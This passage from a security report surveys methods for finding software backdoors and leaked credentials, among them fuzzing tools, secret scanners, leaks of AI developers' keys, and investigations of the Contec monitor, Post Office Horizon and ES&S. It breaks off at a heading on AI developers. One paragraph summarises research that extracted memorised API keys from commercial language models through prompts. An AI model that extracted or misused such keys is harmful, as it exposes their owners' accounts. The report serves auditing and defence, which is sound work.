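Stringer was the only earlier tool still available and working, so Kokkonis and colleagues ran it on the same benchmark. It found 4 of the 17 backdoors and left an average of 308 strings per program to inspect. It missed "let_me_in", a hard-coded password of the kind it was built to find. Stringer was nearly 2,000 times faster, so it may still be useful for a first look at a large collection. The comparison also somewhat disadvantages Stringer, because two of the devices in which it originally found backdoors would not run on modern systems and so weren't in the benchmark.

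### Checking each change to the code

A company that holds its own source code can focus on what has changed. LILY, the tool in *Not In My Git Yard*, fuzzes each new version of a program for ten minutes. It reports an input only if the input triggers a combination of system calls that is unusual for the new version and that doesn't occur when the old version runs on the same input. The second condition filters out unusual behavior that predates the change.

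The researchers planted ROSARUM backdoors in 13 open-source programs and tested LILY on single edits (commits) and on whole releases. LILY detected the backdoor in 90% of runs on commits and 83% on releases. It raised false alarms in 0.2% of runs on harmless commits and 4.3% on harmless releases. It also shows the reviewer where to look. For vsFTPd, for example, it narrowed 1,407 changed lines to the seven that opened the remote command line.

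The 90% figure applies only to code that the fuzzer can reach. It could reach all the planted backdoors, since LILY found each of them at least once, but across 337 real commits it reached only about 32% of the changed lines on average. An attacker could hide a backdoor in the unreached code or switch the testing off, as the attackers who compromised the XZ Utils compression library did. The researchers suggest running LILY as a separate service that the programmers can't disable, which would also make sense at a company worried about its own staff. They recommend an initial audit with ROSA because LILY can't find backdoors that were already in the code when testing began.

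### How false alarms affect the reviewer's workload

Backdoors are rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one contains a backdoor. A detector catches 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean functions. These rates are illustrative and don't describe any particular tool. On average, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
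|---|---|---|---|
| **Backdoored functions** | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| **Clean functions** | about 100 | about 9,899 | 9,999 |

The reviewer gets about 101 flagged functions, and the chance that each one contains the backdoor is 0.9 ÷ 100.9, or about 1 in 112. Checking them all would take under three and a half hours at ROSA's two minutes each, but ROSA gives the reviewer an input that demonstrates the suspicious behaviour. If the detector only names a function, the reviewer may need half an hour to understand it, and checking them all would take about 50 hours. A reviewer who has already dismissed 80 harmless functions may also check the next one less carefully.

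Reducing false alarms therefore helps the reviewer much more than catching the last few backdoors. If the detector caught every backdoor but flagged 1% of clean functions, about 1 flag in 101 would be correct. If it caught 90% of backdoors but flagged only 0.1% of clean functions, it would raise about ten false alarms, and 1 flag in 12 would be correct.

Using two detectors can help or hurt, depending on how the reviewer combines them. Suppose both have the original rates and make errors independently. Checking every function that either one flags raises the detection rate to 99% but gives about 199 false alarms. Checking only functions that both flag leaves about one false alarm but lowers the detection rate to 81%. Sasaki and Shimada (2020), in *Towards a Backdoorless Network Architecture Based on Remote Attestation and Backdoor Inspection*, recommend using several algorithms because each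 misses different kinds of backdoor. In practice, the errors aren't fully independent. For example, hashing the secret password defeats Firmalice and makes the password much harder for a fuzzer to guess.

A search that finds nothing makes a backdoor less likely but doesn't rule one out. Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the program contains one backdoor, and the reviewer correctly dismisses everything the detector flags. The probability of a backdoor is then (0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5), or about 9%. This assumes the 90% detection rate, which may be too high for a carefully hidden backdoor.

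### What the experiments leave out

Synthetic backdoors may be easier to find than authentic ones. With standard starting inputs, ROSA succeeded in 94 of 100 runs on synthetic backdoors but only 55 of 70 on authentic ones. Counting the Belkin runs with specialised inputs instead raises the second figure to 62 of 70. The difference comes from a handful of programs, so it is only weak evidence. It is plausible, though, because a backdoor planted for a benchmark doesn't have to escape colleagues' notice for years.

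The set of authentic backdoors is also incomplete. Kokkonis and colleagues investigated 15 reported cases, but some samples no longer existed and others wouldn't run on modern systems. They left out the XZ Utils backdoor because it responds only to someone with the attacker's private cryptographic key, which a fuzzer can't guess in any reasonable time. A sophisticated attacker who wanted a frontier model's weights might well use a similar design.

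ROSA's definition also requires a key that makes the program behave unusually. The hidden program in ZBT's routers ran its server's commands as part of its normal behaviour, so a tool that detects deviations could easily miss it. The test programs were conventional, such as file servers, image libraries and router software. The experiments did not measure detection in the code that trains and serves AI models, much of which is written in Python and runs across many machines.

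Checking that software is unaltered doesn't fill these gaps. A device can prove that it is running the approved version by reporting a hash of its software, which another machine compares with the hash on record. But as Sasaki and Shimada point out, the two will match if the backdoor was already there when the manufacturer recorded the hash. Juniper's official releases would have passed such a check. Sasaki and Shimada propose attaching the results of a backdoor inspection to the hash, so that a network could refuse uninspected devices. Each inspection would cover only one exact version, so every update would need a new one.

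Some hidden access exists outside the program's code. Tenda's second password was in the router's configuration, so searching the web server's code for fixed passwords would not have found it. ROSA might have found it, but only if the testers had run the server with that configuration loaded. At an AI developer, an administrator can create a powerful cloud account or add someone to a privileged group without changing any code. To find that access, an auditor has to query the running systems. The auditor can also plant harmless test accounts there to measure how much the search misses.

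## Large-scale scans for exposed credentials

Publishing a credential can also give people access that an operator's records don't show. If a developer saves a working key in a public code repository, anyone who finds it can use it, but the access inventory still lists one account with one owner. Secret scanners, which search for such keys, are much simpler and faster than tools that look for backdoors, so companies and academics have run them on billions of web pages and code edits.

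### How a secret scanner works

A scanner first looks for known formats, since many providers give their keys a fixed prefix or structure. For example, secret keys for the payment company Stripe begin with "sk_live". TruffleHog, an open-source scanner, recognises more than 800 types of secret, but some formats are much more distinctive than others. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) ran TruffleHog on about 10 million websites and tested the matches for 14 services. Telegram's keys consist of a number, a colon and a long string, and 85% of those matches worked. TruffleHog's GitHub pattern matches any 40-character string of hexadecimal digits, a format that many tracking numbers and file fingerprints share. Only 119 of the 1.9 million GitHub matches worked, or about 1 in 16,000.

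A search for known formats misses ordinary passwords, as well as keys from any service the scanner's developers haven't added yet. The *Exposure Report* from Wiz, a cloud security company, lists keys for Perplexity, Groq and other AI services among those that traditional scanners often miss.

To find secrets with no known format, scanners measure randomness. The usual measure is Shannon entropy,

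*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the string taken up by each distinct character. A string that repeats one character scores 0 bits per character, and a key that uses 16 different characters equally often scores 4. "let_me_in", the password planted in sudo to test ROSA, scores about 2.7, so a filter set at 3 would ignore it. File fingerprints are as random as keys and cause false alarms.

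The surrounding text helps to separate the two, since a random string after "api_key =" is more suspicious than one after "checksum =". *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), by the scanner vendor GitGuardian, describes a machine-learning filter that uses context in this way and had a precision of about 99% in the company's internal tests. *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (2026) calls for re-evaluating machine-learning detectors in general because of data leakage, in which training material also appears in the test set and inflates the score. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes credentials that existing detectors don't cover, both in the plain-language instructions of add-ons for AI agents and in program output that the agent then reads.

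Finally, the scanner can try the key. TruffleHog sends an Amazon Web Services (AWS) key to a function that returns the account's identifier and changes nothing. A successful reply proves that the key works, but a working key can also fail the check. Demir and colleagues think that three providers blocked their later checks, which would have made working keys look dead. An outsider also can't reach a company's internal database to test a password for it. GitGuardian counts 1.3 million secrets in its customers' systems that it can't test, and it rates 17,000 of them as critical using its own risk score.

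Some developers hide keys from scanners. One told Demir and colleagues that his company scrambled a key in its web pages so that scanning tools wouldn't flag it.

### What the scans found

GitGuardian reports the largest count, 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025. That was 34% more than in 2024, but the number of commits grew by 43%, so secrets per commit fell by about 6%. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cautions that GitGuardian's annual count is a vendor's measurement and not a census, because it depends on what the company counts as a secret and how it handles duplicates. GitGuardian's revision of its 2024 count supports this. The company first reported 23.8 million secrets, but lowered the figure to about 21 million after improving its false-alarm filter and rerunning it on the old data.

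About 1.28 million of the 2025 secrets were keys for AI services, 81% more than the year before. GitGuardian added detectors for AI keys during the year, so part of the increase may come from better detection. GitGuardian also found a secret in 3.2% of commits co-written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. For much of the year the Claude Code commits were about twice as long, so the rate per line may have been similar. By December the two rates per commit had converged.

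In *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, Leon (2025) searched for exposed credentials in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI developers use for training. Leon works for Truffle Security, which makes TruffleHog. In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) examined small applications on three sites that host AI models. In *Secrets Revealed in Container Images*, Dahlmanns and Decker (2023) examined container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run.

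| Study | Sample | Result | Evidence that keys worked | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitGuardian | Public GitHub commits, 2025 | 28.65 million new secrets | Tested for some types only | Scanner vendor |
| Leon | 2.67 billion web pages, December 2024 | 11,908 secrets | All passed a live check | Scanner vendor |
| Demir and colleagues | Landing pages of about 10 million websites, September 2025 | 1,748 keys for 14 services | All passed a live check | University researchers |
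| Wiz | GitHub activity of 50 leading AI companies and their staff, 2025 | Leaks at 65% of companies with a GitHub presence | Wiz calls them verified | Security vendor |
| Gu and colleagues | 972,546 AI applications, September 2024 to December 2025 | 3,418 different tokens in 4,846 applications | Count of detected tokens | Tsinghua University and QI-ANXIN, a security company |
| Dahlmanns and Decker | 337,171 images from Docker Hub, plus 8,076 private registries, published 2023 | Secrets in 8.5% of images | 275,269 internet hosts were using leaked private keys | University researchers |

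These results aren't directly comparable. Leon found nearly seven times as many working keys as Demir and colleagues, but he searched far more pages and found 219 types of secret, while they tested keys for only 14 services. They also criticise his method because Common Crawl saves a page as the server first sends it, and only 5% of the exposures they found were in that version. Most were in scripts that the browser loads afterwards. They add that Leon's count may include keys that the owners meant to be public. Leon's title also overstates what he found, because he scanned one Common Crawl archive and had no access to DeepSeek's training set.

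Counts of exposed credentials can be mostly noise if no one tests whether the credentials work. *Revisiting Third-Party Library Detection* (2025) reports 829,580 leaked secrets in 682 open-source Android projects, or about 1,200 per project, but about 97% of these were matches for a generic key pattern. Demir and colleagues tested about two million candidate credentials and found that 0.09% worked.

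Gu and colleagues' tool flagged 936 applications on the model-hosting site Hugging Face that seemed to write secrets into public logs, even though the developers had stored those secrets as the site recommends. The researchers checked a sample of 500 by hand and confirmed 94, which suggests about 176 in total. They also found 65 applications that checked visitors against a fixed password in the code. One was a Wichita State University tool for choosing a degree subject, and its password opened an administrator's page with students' submissions. Hugging Face already scans for secrets with TruffleHog, but 3,209 applications there still had tokens in their source code.

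### How long exposed keys keep working

The most useful measurements come from retesting the same keys, because this shows whether anyone fixed the problem. GitGuardian retested keys it had confirmed were working in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and over 64% still worked a year later, so owners had disabled fewer than one in ten of the surviving keys in that year. GitGuardian sometimes wrongly describes the 64% as a share of all secrets leaked in 2022. The figure excludes keys that no longer worked when first tested, so the share for all leaked keys must be lower.

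In independent research, Demir and colleagues found keys that had been on public pages for an average of 12 months. They emailed the owners and kept testing the keys. Of 1,175 keys that worked on the day of the first email, 865 still worked two weeks later and 660 (56%) after 172 days. Owners removed keys from their pages faster than they disabled them, and the number of visible exposures halved in two weeks. It then rose again, probably because some sites accidentally republished the same keys in later updates. Removing a key from a page doesn't disable it, and archives may have kept a copy.

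Language models may also retain exposed credentials. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) describes prompts that extracted six keys for DeepSeek and Google services from Qwen3-27B, GPT-Codex 5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. All six also appeared in public GitHub code, so the models had probably memorised them. The researchers chose not to test whether the keys still worked.

Some owners leave a key active because they misjudge what it can do. A developer of firmware for radio transmitters, which many makers of drones and toys use, told Demir and colleagues that his exposed GitHub key could only read public code. The key actually gave full control of the repositories, and he disabled it after checking. Other owners may know the risk but fear an outage, since a key that several systems share is hard to replace without breaking one of them.

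Contacting the organisation that issued a credential seems to work better than contacting its owner. GitGuardian and Google matched leaked private keys to website certificates and wrote to 600 organisations, but fewer than 10% replied. They then contacted the authorities that had issued the certificates, which revoked them all. Leon also contacted service providers instead of about 12,000 website owners, and the providers disabled or replaced several thousand keys. Neither case was a controlled comparison, but an issuer can act without waiting for the owner to respond.

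### Keys that belonged to AI developers

An AI developer can disable leaked keys to its own models because it issues them, provided the warning reaches the right people. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, reports that a technical employee of xAI published one of the company's keys on GitHub. GitGuardian automatically alerted the employee on 2 March 2025. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team, and the repository disappeared within hours.

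That key let anyone send requests under the employee's identity to at least 60 private or fine-tuned models, including an unreleased version of Grok and a model named "grok-spacex-2024-11-04". GitGuardian's chief executive thought that xAI had trained some of them on data from SpaceX and Tesla. Someone with the key could have studied how these models behaved and perhaps extracted confidential information from them. Sending requests to a model doesn't give access to its weights, though, and KrebsOnSecurity does not report that the key allowed anyone to copy them.

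In July 2025 Marko Elez, who worked for the US government's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), published a script containing another xAI key. According to Quartz's *A DOGE staffer just leaked access to xAI’s AI brain*, the key gave access to at least 52 models, including the newly created "grok-4-0709". A review limited to xAI's own staff could easily miss Elez, because he was a government employee. KrebsOnSecurity's *DOGE Denizen Marko Elez Leaked API Key for xAI* (2025) describes the person behind the earlier leak as a DOGE employee too, which conflicts with the site's own report in May.

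In September 2023, Wiz disclosed that a storage token published by Microsoft's AI researchers gave access to an entire storage account. The token was in a link they had put on GitHub for downloading open-source models. The account held 38 terabytes of data, including backups of two employees' computers that contained passwords, keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. The token also allowed changes, so an attacker could have altered the models that other people were downloading. Microsoft's administrators had no list of such tokens, because users could create them without leaving a record in the cloud system.

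Wiz's 2025 study looked at the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI firms. It searched places that ordinary scans skip, such as deleted copies of repositories and employees' personal accounts. One company with no public repositories at all still had a leak. Wiz sells security software and names only two of the companies, so outsiders can't check the 65% figure. It does say what some of the keys could reach:

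- **LangChain**, which makes tools for building AI applications, had exposed keys with permission to manage its account on its own monitoring service. They could also list the organisation's members.
- **ElevenLabs**, a maker of AI voices, had left a key to its own service, at the level it sells to large customers, in a settings file.
- **An unnamed company** had left a Hugging Face token in a deleted copy of a repository. The token opened about 1,000 private models. Employees' keys to another service, Weights & Biases, exposed the training data for many private models.

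Almost half of Wiz's warnings failed to reach the company or got no reply.

Gu and colleagues reported the most recent case in 2026. It involved Replicate, a company that hosts AI models. One of Replicate's official training applications contained an access token for the team's own Hugging Face account, and the same token was in the container images of 76 other applications. It probably spread because Replicate copies a training application into a customer's account when the customer uses it. Correcting the original application would not have removed the token from the copies, so Replicate could end the access only by disabling the token.

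### Private systems and the power of each key

Scans of public sites give no direct evidence about private repositories. GitGuardian, which also scans private code for paying customers, found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories in 2025, against 5.6% of public ones. Developers may well be less careful with code they expect to stay private. But public GitHub also contains many tiny hobby projects with no secrets to leak, and companies that buy a scanner may differ from those that don't. The gap therefore can't be applied to any particular AI developer.

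In late 2025, malicious software called Shai-Hulud 2 collected secrets from the private systems it infected and posted them publicly. GitGuardian analysed the data from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. More than half of the machines were automated build servers, which often hold keys that a whole team shares.

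Code scans, even of private code, also miss secrets that people put elsewhere. In GitGuardian's customer data, 28% of incidents occurred only in tools such as Slack and Jira, where employees paste keys while fixing urgent problems. Secure storage can fail too, as in 2024, when Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets that its users had stored with the site as intended. A scan of public pages would not have revealed that exposure or the secrets exposed inside OpenAI in July 2026 (see "Reported cases at AI developers").

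The number of exposed keys is also a poor measure of how much access they give. Demir and colleagues checked what each of their 119 working GitHub tokens could reach. Together the tokens opened 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private, and could change the code in every one. Thirteen could administer an entire organisation's account. The average was about 82 repositories per token, but some tokens reached none and one reached 3,496. If a company had these 119 tokens and disabled all but that one, it would have disabled 99% of them, but more than a third of the repositories would still be open.

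## Official investigations of regulated software

Courts and some public bodies can demand a company's internal records and question its staff under oath, powers that outside researchers lack even when they can take a router apart or test a leaked key. Officials have looked into hidden access to a hospital monitor through laboratory analysis, to a national accounting system through a lawsuit and then a public inquiry, and to vote-counting computers through a senator's letter. These methods produced quite different kinds of evidence.

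### The Contec patient monitor

The CMS8000 is a bedside monitor that displays a patient's heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen level and other vital signs. Its Chinese manufacturer, Contec, sells it in the United States and Europe, sometimes through companies that put their own names on it. An anonymous researcher reported flaws in the monitor to CISA and supplied part of the device's firmware and some unusual network traffic.

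Contec sent CISA two corrected versions of the firmware, on 9 November and 17 December 2024. While CISA was testing these, it also investigated the traffic. CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025), published on 30 January, describes a function that was in both corrected versions and in the researcher's copy. It works as follows:

1. The monitor switches on its network connection.
2. It connects to a shared folder at a fixed internet address.
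3. It checks whether the folder contains a file named "monitor".
4. If so, it copies everything in the folder over its own programs, replacing any files with the same names.
5. It disconnects.

Whoever controls that address can therefore replace the monitor's software and could make it display false readings. According to public records, the address belonged to a university, which CISA did not name, rather than to Contec or a hospital.

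The monitor also sent patient data to the same address. CISA built a simulated network, created a fake patient and attached a blood pressure cuff, an oxygen sensor and a heart monitor to the device. As soon as the device started up, it connected to the simulated address and began sending the patient's details and readings. On a real network, CISA saw the device try to reach the university but never saw the university's computer communicate with it.

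Contec's December firmware did not solve the problem, because Contec had removed a command that switched on the network connection at start-up, but the hidden function runs that command itself. CISA found this only because it read the new firmware instead of accepting Contec's description of the fix.

CISA judged it "very unlikely" that the function was a way of updating the monitor. A normal updater checks that new files are genuine and records which version it has installed. This function did neither, so a hospital would not know what software its monitors were running. CISA also found it odd that the function used a numerical address instead of a name such as "updates.example.com". Registering a name would tie the server to its owner, while a numerical address "provides some deniability". CISA was more cautious in the analysis than in its title, writing that the function "resembles" a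 reverse backdoor, in which the device makes the connection to the outsider.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, issued its own warning the same day, *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025). It advised hospital staff who rely on the monitor to watch patients from another room to unplug it and find a replacement. Other staff could keep using it at the bedside if they unplugged the network cable and disabled any wireless connection, but should stop using it if they couldn't disable the wireless connection. The FDA also asked staff to look for readings that didn't match the patient's condition. It knew of no injuries, deaths or cybersecurity incidents related to the flaws.

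### Claroty's alternative explanation

Claroty, a company that sells security for medical and industrial devices, bought a CMS8000 and read the firmware from its memory chip. It found the same function but interpreted it differently. Claroty's *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* points out that Contec's manuals print the supposedly hidden address and contain instructions for hospitals to assign it to their own central monitoring computer, so that the monitors can find it. Companies that resell the monitor under other names give similar instructions.

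On this account, Contec's mistake was to use a public internet address that belonged to the university, rather than one reserved for private networks, which would have kept messages inside the hospital. If a hospital sets up its network as the manual instructs, the monitor connects to the hospital's own computer. Otherwise, it may try to reach the university.

Claroty also reported that it could start the update only by pressing a button on the monitor while it booted. If that were the only way, an attacker would need someone at the bedside as well as control of the address. CISA later found another way, explaining in its revised advisory of 25 February 2025, *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)*, that the function it had first reported starts when someone tries to update the device from the user menu. It listed the button as the trigger for a similar function in a separate program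 and credited Claroty with reporting that function.

CISA continued to call the original function a backdoor, but its new description makes the update explanation much more plausible. Most of the features that troubled CISA, such as the missing checks and records, would also be expected in a badly designed updater, so they show that the function is dangerous but not why Contec included it. The address printed in the manual is better evidence about intent, because a company hiding a connection to a spy's server would have little reason to publish the server's address.

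Claroty overstates the evidence, though, when it writes that the manual "demonstrates a lack of malicious intent", because a malicious vendor could also publish the address to avoid suspicion. A hospital also couldn't learn from the address alone that its monitor will switch networking back on, ignore the network settings and overwrite its own programs. The FDA defines a backdoor as hidden functionality "that device users are not told about", so the function arguably still qualifies even if Contec meant no harm.

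The dispute had little effect on what hospitals needed to do. Claroty agreed that they should block the addresses and preferably replace the monitors. In 2022, more than two years before the government warned hospitals, Claroty had shown an audience how an attacker who impersonated the address could take over a CMS8000 and fake a patient's vital signs.

### What happened to Contec afterwards

Contec did not respond to a request for comment, according to The Record's *FDA, CISA warn of backdoor in popular patient monitor*. It later recalled the monitor. RegDataLab's *Contec Medical Systems Co., Ltd*, a summary of FDA data, dates the recall to 10 April 2025 and lists it as Class II, the middle of the FDA's three levels of seriousness. On 2 July, the FDA announced a Contec patch that removes the monitor's networking, so hospitals that install it can no longer view the monitor from another room.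 The patch makes permanent the disconnection that the FDA had told hospitals to make in January by unplugging the network cable.

FDA investigators also inspected Contec's factory in June 2025, where they could examine records unavailable to a laboratory. The agency's warning letter of 2 October, *Contec Medical Systems Co., Ltd* (2025), lists failures throughout the company's quality system. Contec had not adequately investigated the causes of defects. In March, it had closed a corrective action that included a cybersecurity plan without documenting that the plan was complete. The plan's effective date was 5 June, four days before the inspection began. Contec had also sent customers a recall letter with a paragraph that was missing from the copy it gave the FDA. The agency said it was taking steps to stop all of Contec's devices at the US border until the company corrected the violations.

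The letter does not say who wrote the hidden function or why. Inspectors can only use the records a company has kept, and Contec's were poor. When an investigator asked for the software test plan for one of its ultrasound machines, a manager replied that the company didn't keep test plans for work done by outside firms.

Politicians have been more certain about the motive. In June 2025, the Florida Attorney General's Office accused Contec of concealing serious security problems and identified the university as Chinese (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Issues Subpoenas to Companies Selling Medical Devices*, 2025). In March 2026, the governor of Texas told state health agencies and public universities to list every state-owned medical device that can send data over a network or accept remote access (FOX 7 Austin, *Texas Governor orders cybersecurity audit of Chinese medical devices*, 2026).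 A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced on 24 June would have the FDA and CISA review older networked devices from China (Senator Tom Cotton's office, *Cotton Introduces Bill to Protect Americans from Chinese-Made Medical Devices*, 2026). The Texas list would be useful whatever Contec intended, because it covers devices by what they can do. A review limited to Chinese products would miss similar problems in devices made elsewhere.

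### An undocumented account in hospital software

B. Braun, a German company that makes infusion pumps, sells a healthcare server program called OnlineSuite. In June 2025, B. Braun (2025) disclosed that the program had an undocumented administrator account that customers could not deactivate. GCVE (2025), a public database of software flaws, lists version 3.0 as affected by the flaw, CVE-2025-3321. The pumps run separate software, and B. Braun said the flaw did not affect patients' safety.

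The account works only for someone already using the server, so nobody can misuse it over a network and the risk comes mostly from insiders. A technician with a limited login, for example, might use it to gain full control. A hospital that knew about the account could only wait for B. Braun's patch.

Fabian Weber and Florian Hauser of CODE WHITE, a German security firm, reported the account and two other flaws to B. Braun. The company acknowledged all three and said it had received no reports of exploitation. No court or regulator seems to have forced the admission. B. Braun did not say why the account existed or how long it had been there, and nobody had the power to make it explain.

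### The Post Office Horizon system

British subpostmasters spent about a decade trying to prove that others could change their branch accounts in Horizon, the accounting system that the Post Office began introducing in 1999. ICL, a company that Fujitsu owned, built Horizon, and Fujitsu ran it. Self-employed subpostmasters managed most branches, and the Post Office generally made them repay any shortfall that Horizon showed. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences in cases that involved Horizon data, and the Post Office brought most of the prosecutions.

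Many subpostmasters said that the missing money had never existed. If Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely, one of them might have caused the shortfall by mistake. Suppose Horizon wrongly showed a branch £500 short, and a support worker tried to correct this but entered the £500 with the wrong sign. The branch would then appear £1,000 short, and a subpostmaster who did not know about the correction could not explain the difference. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence in their records.

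The Post Office repeatedly denied that such access existed. Michael Rudkin, a subpostmaster, said he had watched a Fujitsu employee alter branch figures during a visit to the company's offices in 2008. In 2015 Richard Roll, who had worked in Fujitsu's support team from 2001 to 2004, told the BBC's *Panorama* that he and his colleagues had entered branch systems without the subpostmasters' knowledge. The Post Office replied that neither it nor Fujitsu could edit transactions that a branch had recorded. This answer was misleading even on a narrow reading, because a person who can add a transaction can change a branch's balance without editing an existing one.

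Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, led a lawsuit that began in 2016 and grew to 555 claimants. Both sides had to disclose relevant documents, and the claimants asked for Fujitsu's log of known errors in Horizon. The Post Office at first resisted, disputing that it was relevant. Once the claimants had the log, the expert witnesses could compare the Post Office's assurances with what support staff had written at the time.

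Cross-examination and competing witness statements were just as important. Stephen Parker, who ran Fujitsu's support team, first said Roll was wrong to claim that staff could insert transactions at a branch's own counter, but accepted that it was possible after Roll gave more detail. Torstein Godeseth, a senior Fujitsu engineer, had told the court that anyone could recognise such insertions by their counter number, which would be above 32, a range no branch used. He later had to correct this, because staff who inserted a transaction at the counter itself could make it look like the branch's own.

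In *Bates v Post Office (No 6: Horizon Issues)*, decided on 16 December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found that Fujitsu had been able to insert, edit and delete transaction data without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. He also found that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls, and had done so. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by an Act in 2024.

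A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, which in 2021 gained the legal power to compel evidence, examined what the Post Office had known. Its documents included a 2014 briefing in which the accounting firm Deloitte explained that Fujitsu staff with sufficient database privileges could change branch data, so the Post Office had this information before it answered *Panorama*. In the first volume of his final report, published in July 2025, Williams concluded that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the early version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office had nevertheless maintained that Horizon's data was always accurate.

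### What the Horizon logs could prove

The Post Office often relied on records from Horizon's audit archive. The archive's digital seal could show that nobody had changed a record since it was archived, but not who had made the original entry. If a support worker inserted a transaction under a subpostmaster's identity, the archive would preserve it under the subpostmaster's name.

Another set of logs covered the Fujitsu users with the most extensive access. The version of Horizon introduced in 2010 kept branch accounts in a central database, and a role called APPSUP let staff change almost anything in it. The logs showed that staff had used this role more than 2,000 times between 2009 and 2018. One support worker wrote in an internal record that the team used it when they went "off piste". Ernst & Young, the Post Office's auditor, had criticised the control of such privileges in 2011.

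However, there were no such logs before 2009, and until 2015 they recorded only when privileged users logged in and out. They could show that someone had the opportunity to change an account, but not whether they did. An AI developer would have the same gap if its logs showed only that an administrator had connected to its weight storage.

Support tickets filled part of the gap, because staff sometimes described what they had changed and why. A ticket is good evidence that staff intervened, but a missing ticket is much weaker evidence that they didn't, because busy staff may not have recorded everything. Nobody can now say how often Fujitsu's staff changed branch accounts in the early years.

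These gaps also make it hard to prove that remote changes caused losses. The judge found that such changes were possible and could affect a branch's balance, but he did not find that they had caused any particular claimant's loss. Bugs may well have caused more shortfalls than support staff did. But the prosecutions had needed to rule out other explanations, and the records were not enough to do that.

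### Remote access to election computers

Election Systems & Software (ES&S) is the largest supplier of voting equipment in the United States. In February 2018 a company spokesman told The New York Times that no employee, including long-serving staff, knew of its voting systems ever being sold with remote-access software. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon sent the company questions in March. In April ES&S replied that it had supplied pcAnywhere, a program for controlling a computer remotely, to "a small number of customers between 2000 and 2006".

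The public learned of the letter in July, when the news site Motherboard obtained a copy. According to Motherboard's report, as relayed by the Washington Times (2018), ES&S had installed pcAnywhere and modems so that its technicians could fix problems remotely. The software was on election-management systems, which officials use to add up results, not on voting machines. ES&S-made management systems counted at least 60% of US ballots in 2006, but that figure doesn't measure how many of those systems had pcAnywhere.

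ES&S said it had configured the software to allow only outgoing connections. This would have stopped a stranger from dialling in, but an outgoing connection can also give an outsider control, as with ZBT's routers. Motherboard also noted that thieves had stolen the software's source code in 2006 and that it later leaked online, so attackers could have searched it for weaknesses.

The February denial and the April admission may both have been sincere. The spokesman described what employees knew, and the installations had ended more than ten years earlier. Checking old sales or service records would have produced a different answer from asking employees. According to The Washington Times, ES&S never publicly explained the change. Wyden said the company had not answered his further questions, and a single senator has no power to make it answer.

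ES&S told Wyden that it stopped preinstalling pcAnywhere in late 2007, after new federal standards prohibited nonessential software on election systems. The current standards, which the US Election Assistance Commission (EAC) adopted in 2021, also prohibit connections to outside networks. But some systems in use are still certified under older standards, and federal certification is voluntary unless a state requires it.

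Certification applies to a specific version of a system, so the EAC also controls later changes. Under the EAC's *Engineering Change Orders* (2024), a testing laboratory must review even minor changes to a certified system's hardware, documentation or data, and the EAC must then approve them. The manufacturer must submit larger changes for testing. The EAC publishes a list of approved minor changes, with the manufacturer, the affected system and the date. A manufacturer that wanted to add remote access today would have to tell a laboratory.

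These rules depend on the manufacturer reporting the change. A technician could still install a program on one county's computer without telling anyone, and the EAC's list would not change. To catch this, someone has to compare the software on the machine with the certified version.

### What made each company's account testable

| Case | What brought out the facts | How long it took | What remained unknown |
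|---|---|---|---|
| Contec monitor | CISA's laboratory analysis | 82 days from Contec's first corrected firmware to the public warning | Who wrote the function and why |
| Horizon | Court disclosure and cross-examination, then a public inquiry | More than three years from lawsuit to judgment, and about 20 years after Horizon's introduction | How often staff changed accounts in the early years |
| ES&S | A senator's questions | Less than two months from questions to admission, but up to 18 years after the first installations | Which customers had the software, and whether anyone misused it |
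| OnlineSuite | A private report by researchers | Not public | How long the account had existed and why |

The senator's letter was the quickest method, but ES&S chose what to put in its answer. The lawsuit was very slow and expensive, but it let opponents test each answer against documents and other witnesses. Without Roll's evidence and the internal records, the court might have accepted Fujitsu's first account of what its staff could do. Laboratory analysis did not depend on anyone's honesty, and it showed that Contec's December fix had left the hidden function in place. But it could not establish from the firmware what Contec had told its customers, and CISA's analysis did not mention the manuals that Claroty found so important.

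The times in the table also depend on when someone with authority began to investigate. Rudkin had described the access 11 years before the judge ruled, and Claroty demonstrated its attack on the Contec monitor long before the FDA's warning. Both reports were credible, and the delays occurred because nobody had the power or the inclination to check them.

A court cannot compel a company to hand over records that do not exist. Fujitsu could not produce a record of what its privileged users did before 2009, and Contec could not produce test plans it had never kept.

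## Reported cases at AI developers

Most of what the public knows about privileged access at frontier AI developers comes from the companies and from journalists, who often rely on unnamed sources. A company can check its own logs, so it usually knows more than anyone else about what an intruder reached, but it has an incentive to make the incident sound small. A security firm that has broken into a company's systems has the opposite incentive. Courts have contributed little so far, and prosecutors' claims are only allegations until a court decides the case.

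### A contractor's login to Claude Mythos Preview

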